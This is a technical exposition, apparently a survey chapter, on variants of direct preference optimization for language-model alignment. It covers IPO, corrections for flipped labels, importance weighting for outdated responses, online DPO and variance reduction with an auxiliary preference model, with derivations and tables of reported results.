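As preferences become more one-sided, the margin that minimizes DPO's loss grows without limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability gap must shift by 22 nats to match a 90% preference and by 46 nats to match a 99% preference. If people always prefer the same response, every increase in the margin reduces the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the result as overfitting to the preferences at the expense of the KL penalty.

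Such certainty is common in training data even when people are divided. Most datasets label each pair once, so a pair with a true preference of 70% appears in the data as 100%. A flexible policy can then keep increasing the margin on every training pair. In the two-stage pipeline, the same labels also push the reward model toward extreme rewards, but in practice it tends to underfit extreme preferences, and its moderate rewards keep the policy near the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that DPO loses this regularization by removing the reward model.

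Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in reply. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy $\mu$, such as the reference policy. This lies between 0 and 1, so with a KL coefficient of $\tau$ the optimal policy can't shift any log-probability gap by more than $1/\tau$. The loss on a pair is

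$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Each label pulls the gap toward a shift of $1/(2\tau)$ in favor of the response marked as preferred. If a fraction $q$ of labels favor one response, the pulls balance at a shift of $(2q-1)/(2\tau)$ toward that response. The table compares the best shifts for a single pair when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1.

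| True preference | DPO shift (nats) | IPO shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO's squared loss does not necessarily reduce gradient variance. In DPO, the weight on a pair can at most double from its starting value, to 1, whereas the corresponding factor in IPO grows in proportion to the distance from the target. With $\tau = 0.1$, a pair whose gap has moved 20 nats in the wrong direction has five times its starting influence, so a few badly misordered pairs can dominate a batch more than they would under DPO.

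IPO doesn't need preferences to fit Bradley-Terry, but its solution depends on which responses serve as opponents, as an explicit formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the three responses are equally common, each wins half of its comparisons on average, and IPO leaves the policy unchanged. If B makes up 60% of the responses and A and C 20% each, A wins 54% on average and C only 46%. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO then multiplies A's probability relative to C by 2.2, although people prefer C to A. DPO also gets this pair wrong, since its best fit to the same mix of comparisons predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

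IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their one-word experiments with IPO. IPO can also leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero loss if the reference gap is below $-1/(2\tau)$, which is −5 nats when $\tau$ is 0.1.

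*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy for overfitting to a finite dataset. Its method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset, then favors responses to which all of them give a reasonably high probability. A response that looks good in only one part of the data therefore gains little. PEPO outperformed DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, but it has to run several policies when generating text.

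Evidence on whether IPO produces better models than DPO is mixed. Gopalan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MMLU-Pro, where IPO scored 31.7% and DPO 27.1%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.4%, against 25.1% for DPO.

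## Correcting for wrong labels and outdated responses

A developer who knows exactly how an error enters the data can often cancel its average effect by reweighting the loss. Two common examples are labels that mark the wrong response as preferred and responses that come from an older or different model than the one in training. Both corrections remove bias, but they also make some gradients larger, which increases variance.

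### A loss that cancels flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of naming the wrong response. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the DPO loss at margin $\Delta$. Swapping the label changes the sign of the margin, so a wrong label turns $\mathcal{L}(\Delta)$ into $\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$. The goal is a combination $A\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) + B\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$ that equals the clean loss on average, even though it uses the recorded label. Averaged over possible flips, the combination is

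$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B\big]\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) + \big[\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B\big]\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the margin under the correct label. The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving for $A$ and $B$ gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

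With 10% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is $1.125\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) - 0.125\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$. As the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the labels carry less information and the coefficients grow in magnitude without limit.

An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, has a plus sign and no denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta).$$

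Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. It is easy to confuse with robust DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the conservative DPO loss, which has the plus sign, under the name robust DPO, so the results it reports for robust DPO may be for conservative DPO.

Robust DPO and conservative DPO change the weight on each pair's gradient but not the direction term. If plain DPO gives a pair the weight $w$, robust DPO gives it $w + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and conservative DPO gives it $w - \varepsilon$. Suppose a pair has a margin of zero, so its clean weight is 0.5, and its label has a 10% chance of being wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$). A wrong label pushes the parameters as hard in the wrong direction as a correct label pushes them in the right one, so the average push under plain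 DPO is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Method | Weight | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with clean labels | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Plain DPO | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.090 |
| Robust DPO | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.141 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.058 |

Robust DPO restores the average gradient that clean labels would give, but it has the highest variance. At this margin, however, the three methods with flipped labels differ only in scale. The standard deviation is 75% of the average in each, so changing the learning rate would make one match another.

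At large margins, the methods push in different directions on average. If $w$ now stands for the clean weight, the average push is $w$ for robust DPO, $w - 0.1$ for plain DPO and $w - 0.18$ for conservative DPO, while the variances stay as they are in the table. At a margin of 3, the clean weight is 0.047. Robust DPO still pushes the margin up by that amount on average, but plain DPO pushes it down by 0.053 and conservative DPO by 0.133.

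The methods therefore converge to different margins. Suppose people truly prefer one response 90% of the time. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the recorded labels favor that response only 82% of the time. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that plain DPO converges to the log-odds of the recorded preference, which here gives a margin of 1.52 instead of the correct 2.20. Conservative DPO in effect flips the labels a second time, which lowers the preference to 75.6% and the margin to 1.13. Robust DPO recovers the correct margin of 2.20.

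### The price of the correction

Chowdhury and colleagues analyze robust DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, with a reference policy that covers those features well. They prove that flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the preference labels multiplies their bound on the method's error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Reaching the same guarantee as with correct labels therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

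The correction also worsens the overfitting that occurs when each pair has only one label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, robust DPO's weight never falls below 0.125, however large the margin, so training keeps increasing the margin even on pairs with wrong labels. Conservative DPO limits this overfitting, although it worsens the bias from flipped labels. Its weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.20 and turns negative beyond that, so training reduces any larger margin.

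Robust DPO also requires the flip rate, which can't be determined from single labels. A true preference of 90% with 10% flips produces the same data as a true preference of 82% with none. If the developer guesses too high and assumes 20% flips in this example, the corrected preference is (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%, and no finite margin fits it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as a setting to tune.

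They also write down a third loss and set it aside, the exact likelihood of the recorded label:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The exact likelihood loss has its minimum in the right place, although, as they object, its average differs from the clean DPO loss. In the example, the bracket equals the recorded 82% exactly when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 90%. An unbiased loss is therefore convenient but not necessary for reaching the right optimum. The exact likelihood is also much less noisy once the policy has learned something. At a margin of 3, a flipped label pushes the wrong way with a weight of 1.08 under robust DPO and 0.26 under the exact likelihood. The drawback is that the loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a confidently wrong policy, so it gives both small gradients.

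### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO in 2024 on a film-review task like the one in the original DPO experiments. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Conservative DPO was at a disadvantage because, at this flip rate, the margin that minimizes its loss is only 0.08 even for a response that everybody prefers.

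A second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data with its original labels, whose error rate is unknown. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51.2% over that of the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The team chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ because it suited robust DPO best and then used the same value for conservative DPO, so the comparison somewhat favors robust DPO.

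These models are old, but more recent work supports the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. The table gives each method's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a positive number means the method beat plain DPO.

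| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

The sampling error from 800 comparisons is at most 3.5 points, so robust DPO's lead over plain DPO and conservative DPO's deficit are both far too large to be due to chance. IPO also lost to plain DPO in all six settings. Of the three methods in the worked example, conservative DPO has the least variable gradient and robust DPO the most variable, yet robust DPO produced better models than conservative DPO, so bias mattered more than variance with this much label noise.

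In the table, Dr. DPO, which guards against a worst-case shift in the data, beat Robust DPO in five of the six settings. Qu and colleagues' own method, PACMR-DPO, beat Robust DPO in all six, though by only 2 points on dialogue with 40% flips. PACMR-DPO uses a small network to weight each pair based on the implicit rewards of both responses. The team trains this network to make the policy's preferences consistent when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back, so it needs no clean labels. On summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correctly labelled pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones.

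### How well a method can spot individual errors

Robust DPO corrects for wrong labels on average, without identifying which ones are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to identify them. They start from an ordinary DPO fit and give each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. A reliability of 1 keeps the label, one half ignores the pair, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. The method alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy.

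In their language-model tests, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The higher win rate is a little surprising for a method that only corrects for flipped labels. Either the original labels already contained many errors, or giving less weight to pairs that are hard for the policy helps for some other reason.

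Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on all such methods. Suppose the true margin $d$ of a pair is known and its label is as likely to be flipped as not. Then even the best possible test, using one label, misjudges whether it was flipped with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of labels favor the lower-reward response when the reward margin is 1, and 5% do when it is 3. Such a label may therefore be an error or ordinary disagreement. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of $n$ pairs would require margins of about $\log n$, or 11 for 60,000 pairs. Pairs with small margins need more labels, and reweighting the existing data is no substitute.

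### Importance weights for outdated responses

Even with perfect labels, the responses in a fixed dataset gradually stop resembling those the policy would generate. If the policy is misspecified, this mismatch matters even with unlimited data, because the mix of pairs determines which preferences the policy fits.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen et al., 2025) identifies another problem with outdated responses. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a constant, a term that rewards a larger margin, and a term proportional to the squared margin. The squared term restrains the policy. If the current policy generated the responses, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. If an older policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies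 are close. In a small example with four possible responses and a low $\beta$, the gradient of the squared term pointed away from that of the KL penalty.

Importance weighting corrects the mix without new responses. Suppose the old policy writes a response 10% of the time and the current policy would write it 30% of the time. The response is three times too rare in the data, so each occurrence should count three times. In general, for any quantity $f$,

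$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)],$$

because the old probability cancels. A preference pair has two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same weights to retrain reward models and show that the labels need no ratio of their own, since people's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

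The trouble is that each ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their total is roughly normal. Over $m$ tokens the variance of the total is $0.01m$. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. As a share of the data it is

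$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\omega]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\omega^2]} = e^{-0.01m},$$

where $\omega$ is the importance weight. At 100 tokens this is 37%, and at 400 tokens it is 2%. In the second case, about 2% of the examples carry half of the total weight. Both responses in a pair count toward $m$, so two responses of 200 tokens are enough to reach this point. The estimate is still unbiased, but a dataset of 60,000 such pairs would be worth about 1,100.

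### Capping the weights

Nguyen and colleagues call their method IS-DAAs, for importance sampling in direct alignment algorithms, the family that includes DPO and IPO. They use the reference policy as the old policy, multiply each pair's loss by its importance weight, and cap the weight at a fixed value. The formula in the paper has a maximum where the text describes a cap. The method needs no extra passes through the network, because DPO already computes all four log-probabilities.

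The best cap in their experiments was $e^1$, or about 2.7. In the example with normal log-ratios, such a cap would have the following effect:

| Tokens in the pair | Effective sample, no cap | Effective sample, capped | Average weight, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 0.87 |
| 400 | 2% | 29% | 0.49 |

Without a cap, the average weight is 1, so the amount by which the capped average falls below 1 measures the bias that the cap reintroduces. At 400 tokens, the cap discards half the total weight, all of it from the responses that the current policy favors most strongly compared with the old one. This shifts the weighted average back toward the old policy's responses, which is the error the weights are meant to remove. A control variate can reduce variance without adding bias.

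Instead of capping the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which brings them closer to 1. In the 400-token example, a power of 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 2% to 37%. But for language models they set $\eta$ to 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, and weights this close to 1 correct almost nothing. In a single run, their method still raised the win rate on summaries from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 68.6% after one round of retraining the reward model. A version that kept the original reward model and only moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy reached 67.5%.

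For IS-DAAs, the main evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B. On summaries, with a separate reward model as the judge, most of the competing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the first pass when $\beta$ was 0.01, and then got worse as the policy drifted. The importance-weighted version of DPO kept improving or held steady, and it stayed much closer to the reference policy. The results on other tasks, with $\beta = 0.05$, were:

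| Method | Anthropic dialogues, judged by GPT-4 | Anthropic dialogues, judged by a reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 81.8% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with capped importance weights | 74.0% | 84.6% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The dialogue results are averages of three runs with standard deviations below one point, so those gains are probably real. The gains on the other two benchmarks are small, and χ-PO, a method with a stronger penalty for drifting, scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (6.9%).

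It is less clear that correcting the mix of responses produced the gains. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average importance ratio fell during training because the stored responses became less likely under the policy. If the log-ratio of each response in a pair is −3, the pair's weight is 0.0025 and it has almost no influence. The method therefore gradually stops learning from the data, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. This may well be useful, but a developer could get some of the same benefit by stopping plain DPO at the right time. The weights are also inexact on these tasks because other models wrote the Anthropic and UltraFeedback responses, so dividing by the reference policy's probability does not correct for how the responses were generated.

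### Weighted Preference Optimization

Often nobody has access to the model that wrote the responses, so the correct ratio can't be computed. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and co-authors proposed in 2024, instead multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, or by a scaled version of them, so that pairs the policy is more likely to write get more weight.

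Ackermann and colleagues object that this is not a valid off-policy correction. The weight is the importance ratio without its denominator, so it would be correct only if the old policy had generated every possible response equally often. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and both the old and the current policy generate them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The data already have the right mix, so every importance weight should be 1. WPO instead assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which counts the responses' probabilities twice and raises the common response's share of the total weight from 90% to 99%. Removing the denominator avoids the very large ratios that arise when the old policy assigned a response a very low probability, but it also changes the target.

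They nonetheless call WPO a reasonable heuristic and report that it consistently improves on DPO, though their own results are more mixed. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with a large reward model as the judge.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
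| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

WPO did better in three of the six comparisons. Only the first row averages several runs (three, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points for WPO), so most of these differences could be chance. WPO seems to help a little on summaries, but these results show no sign that it helps on chat.

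### Generating new pairs during training

Online DPO removes the mismatch by sampling responses from the current policy. Every importance weight is then 1, so the effective sample size equals the batch size.

Fresh responses also solve a problem that no weighting scheme can. Suppose the old policy writes an excellent response once in 10,000 attempts, while the current policy would write it half the time. The correct importance weight is 5,000, but a sample of 1,000 old responses has only about a 10% chance of containing the excellent one. If it is absent, there is nothing to weight, and the estimate omits half of what the current policy writes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that the DPO loss determines the relative probabilities of the responses that can occur in the data, but not how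 the policy should divide its remaining probability among the others. They also show that, when responses don't share parameters, a gradient step makes a response more likely if and only if it wins more comparisons against its opponents in the data than the policy predicts, and that the step does not update a response that never appears.

Kim and colleagues study a version of online DPO that works in rounds. Each round trains on the current dataset, generates a new one with the improved policy, and makes that policy the next reference policy. Changing the reference policy also changes the objective. If every round reached its optimum, each would multiply the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $T$ rounds would produce the best policy for a penalty coefficient of $\beta/T$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. A fair comparison with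 offline DPO should therefore tune $\beta$ for both methods. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of fresh data may come partly from a weaker penalty.

The Apertus results remain the clearest measured evidence for fresh pairs, although the online and offline DPO runs also used different judges. Fresh pairs require generating and judging responses throughout training, whereas importance weights and WPO add almost no computation. When the responses are short and only slightly out of date, capped weights keep most of the sample and are worth trying first. When the responses are long and come from a very different model, the weights are either too noisy to use or need so much capping that they correct little, so generating new responses works better.

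Online DPO still depends on its labels. An automatic judge also mislabels pairs, and its errors are unlikely to be random flips that occur at the same rate for every pair, as robust DPO assumes. For example, if the judge consistently favors longer answers, the policy learns to write longer answers, and the next round of pairs contains more of them for the judge to reward.

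## Reducing variance with a second preference model

Capping importance weights makes them less noisy but brings back some of the bias. A control variate avoids this trade-off. It subtracts from a noisy estimate a second quantity that tends to rise and fall with it, then adds back that quantity's known average. In preference training, the second quantity can come from an auxiliary preference model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses people would choose.

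### Control variates

The table shows an example with a one-parameter model and a dataset of four equally common preference pairs. For each pair, it gives the gradient, a prediction of the gradient that takes little compute to make, and a corrected gradient. The corrected gradient is the gradient minus its prediction, plus the average prediction, which is 0.1.

| Pair | Gradient | Prediction | Corrected gradient |
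|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

One corrected pair gives as precise a gradient estimate as the average of 37 uncorrected pairs. The predictions average 0.1, half the true gradient of 0.2, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the correction subtracts each prediction and adds their average back. Adding back the wrong average would bias it. For example, adding 0.3 instead of 0.1 would make the corrected gradients average 0.4, twice the true value.

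For a quantity $A$ and a control variate $C$, a coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(A - \lambda(C - \mathbb{E}[C])\big) = \mathrm{Var}(A) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,C) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C).$$

The best coefficient is $\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)/\mathrm{Var}(C)$, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $A$ and $C$. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. If $A$ and $C$ have equal variances and the coefficient is 1, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the variance unchanged, and a lower correlation increases it.

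The average of the control variate is rarely known exactly, but predictions are cheap, so one can estimate it from a large sample without labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, with $L$ labelled examples, $U$ unlabelled ones, labels $Z_j$ and predictions $g(W_j)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(W_j) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(Z_j - \lambda\, g(W_j)\big).$$

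The prediction-powered estimator is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however poor the predictions, and with a suitable $\lambda$ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone. Researchers mostly use it to evaluate language models, combining a few human judgments with many automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

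### The loss of auxiliary-model VRPO

In 2025, Ye and co-authors built a training loss on the same principle and called the method variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). Zhu and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated method used to train LLaDA 1.5, which reduces noise in likelihood estimates, so "auxiliary-model VRPO" is a clearer name for Ye and co-authors' method.

Let $z$ be 1 if the labeler preferred response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta$ be the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ the usual DPO loss. The auxiliary model gives a probability $\hat q$ that people prefer $y_1$, which makes it possible to predict the loss on a pair without a label:

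$$\bar\ell(y_1,y_2) = \hat q\,\mathcal{L}(\Delta) + (1-\hat q)\,\mathcal{L}(-\Delta).$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VRPO}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\ell(y_1,y_2,z)\big]}_{\text{loss on human labels}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\bar\ell(y_1,y_2)\big]}_{\text{predicted loss, same pairs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}\big[\bar\ell(y_1^*,y_2^*)\big]}_{\text{predicted loss, fresh pairs}}.$$

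Here $\ell$ is $\mathcal{L}(\Delta)$ or $\mathcal{L}(-\Delta)$, depending on the label. The fresh pairs are unlabeled responses to the same prompts, sampled from the reference policy.

If the reference policy also generated the stored responses, stored and fresh pairs are random draws from the same distribution. The predicted loss then has the same average on both, so the two predicted terms cancel on average, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. This holds even if the auxiliary model is badly wrong, because its errors enter once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The argument does not depend on the logistic function either, and Ye and co-authors' ablation applies the correction to a hinge loss, which is zero for any pair with a margin above 1.

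With the logistic loss, the two parts that use stored pairs simplify. Because $\mathcal{L}(\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(-\Delta) = -\Delta$, their difference for one pair is

$$\ell(y_1,y_2,z) - \bar\ell(y_1,y_2) = -(z-\hat q)\,\Delta.$$

If a pair has a margin of 0.3, the label favors $y_1$, and the auxiliary model gives that label a probability of 80%, then the loss on the label is 0.554 and the predicted loss is 0.614. The difference is −0.06, or −0.2 × 0.3.

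Under DPO, the gradient from a stored pair moves its margin $\Delta$ in proportion to $z - p$, where $z$ is the human label and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the policy's prediction. For stored pairs, auxiliary-model VRPO replaces $p$ with the auxiliary model's prediction $\hat q$, which makes the factor $z - \hat q$. A fresh pair moves its own margin in proportion to $\hat q - p$. Fresh pairs therefore pull the policy's predictions toward the auxiliary model's, while the human labels on stored pairs correct for the auxiliary model's errors.

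This form of the loss has two weaknesses on a finite dataset. First, the stored part is linear in the margin, so it has no minimum. In the example, it falls by 0.2 for every unit the margin grows, however large the margin already is, and only the fresh pairs can limit the margin, through the parameters they share with the stored pairs. Second, if the auxiliary model has memorized the labels, $\hat q$ equals $z$ on every stored pair, the stored parts cancel, and the policy simply imitates the auxiliary model. The usual safeguard against this is cross-fitting, which splits the dataset into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

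### What happens when one of the models is wrong

An estimate is doubly robust if it relies on two models but needs only one of them to be right. In auxiliary-model VRPO, these are the auxiliary preference model and the reference policy. The reference policy is right if it matches whatever produced the stored responses. A correct reference policy is enough, for the reason already given.

Suppose that the auxiliary model is right and the reference policy is wrong. On average, the loss on human labels then cancels the predicted loss on the same pairs, because a correct $\hat q$ is the average label. This leaves the predicted loss on fresh pairs, which is what DPO would minimize if people labelled an unlimited number of them. If the policy can express the true preferences and the fresh pairs cover the relevant responses, minimizing this loss gives the right policy. If the policy can't express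 those preferences, the best fit depends on the mix of pairs, and a wrong reference policy still changes what the policy learns. Double robustness in its full sense therefore also requires a policy that can fit the preferences.

When both models are wrong, the error in the average loss on fresh pairs is a sum over possible pairs. Each term is the auxiliary model's error on a pair multiplied by the error in the estimate of how often the reference policy generates that pair. If each error is about 10%, their product is about 1%, so two fairly good models can give a very accurate loss.

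A more flexible auxiliary model leaves the policy's flexibility unchanged. The policy's implicit reward still gives each response a single number, so with a correct reference policy, auxiliary-model VRPO has the same best fit as DPO and is only meant to reach it with less error. AuxDPO has a similar name, but it changes the target rather than the variance, because Gopalan and colleagues enlarge the set of rewards that training can fit.

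### The variance theorem

Ye and co-authors' variance theorem is about the fitted parameters at the end of training. Their variance is how much they would differ if the whole dataset were collected again. For a large number of pairs $n$, the standard formula for the covariance of parameters that minimize an average loss is $H^{-1} S H^{-1}/n$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the expected loss at its minimum, and $S$ is the covariance of a single pair's gradient $s$ at that point. With a correct reference policy, the correction leaves the expected loss and $H$ as they were, so it can help only by reducing $S$. The law of total variance splits $S$ into three parts:

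$$S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x,y_1,y_2)\big]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x,y_1,y_2] \mid x\big)\big]}_{\text{response noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prompt noise}}.$$

- **Label noise** arises because people disagree about the same pair. It stays, since even a perfect auxiliary model predicts only how often people choose a response, not what a particular labeler did.
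- **Response noise** arises because the dataset happens to contain some responses to a prompt and not others. A perfect auxiliary model removes it, given unlimited fresh pairs, by averaging over everything the reference policy might have written.
- **Prompt noise** also stays, because the fresh pairs answer the same prompts as the stored ones.

The size of the response noise depends on how well the policy can fit the preferences. Averaged over labels, a pair's gradient is proportional to $q - p$, the true preference minus the policy's prediction. If the best-fitting policy predicts every preference correctly, this average is zero for every pair, and there is no response noise to remove. Maximum likelihood is then already as precise as a large-sample estimate can be, so a correct auxiliary model brings no asymptotic gain, and an inaccurate one adds noise. The correction helps only where the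 policy is misspecified and the auxiliary model predicts preferences better than the policy does.

If every pair has the same true preference $q$ and the same prediction $p$, then, up to a shared factor, label noise contributes $q(1-q)$ to the gradient's mean square and the rest is $(q-p)^2$. The last column gives the largest reduction a perfect auxiliary model could achieve, assuming no prompt noise.

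| True preference | Policy's prediction | Label noise | Squared misfit | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 84% | 70% | 0.134 | 0.020 | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.090 | 0.160 | 64% |

The row with 60% and 50% is for the preference cycle discussed earlier. Even in that case, a perfect auxiliary model would reduce the variance by only 4%, because nearly all of the noise comes from the labels. Reducing the variance by 13% has about the same effect as adding 15% more labelled pairs. The reduction can be large only when preferences are strong and the policy fails to fit them.

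With $M$ fresh pairs for each stored one, the correction removes the stored pair's response noise but adds $1/M$ as much through the fresh pairs. The response noise is therefore unchanged with one fresh pair per stored pair and falls by three quarters with four. Scaling both predicted losses by $\lambda = M/(M+1)$, the kind of tuning used in prediction-powered inference, leaves $1/(M+1)$ of the response noise instead, so even one fresh pair halves it.

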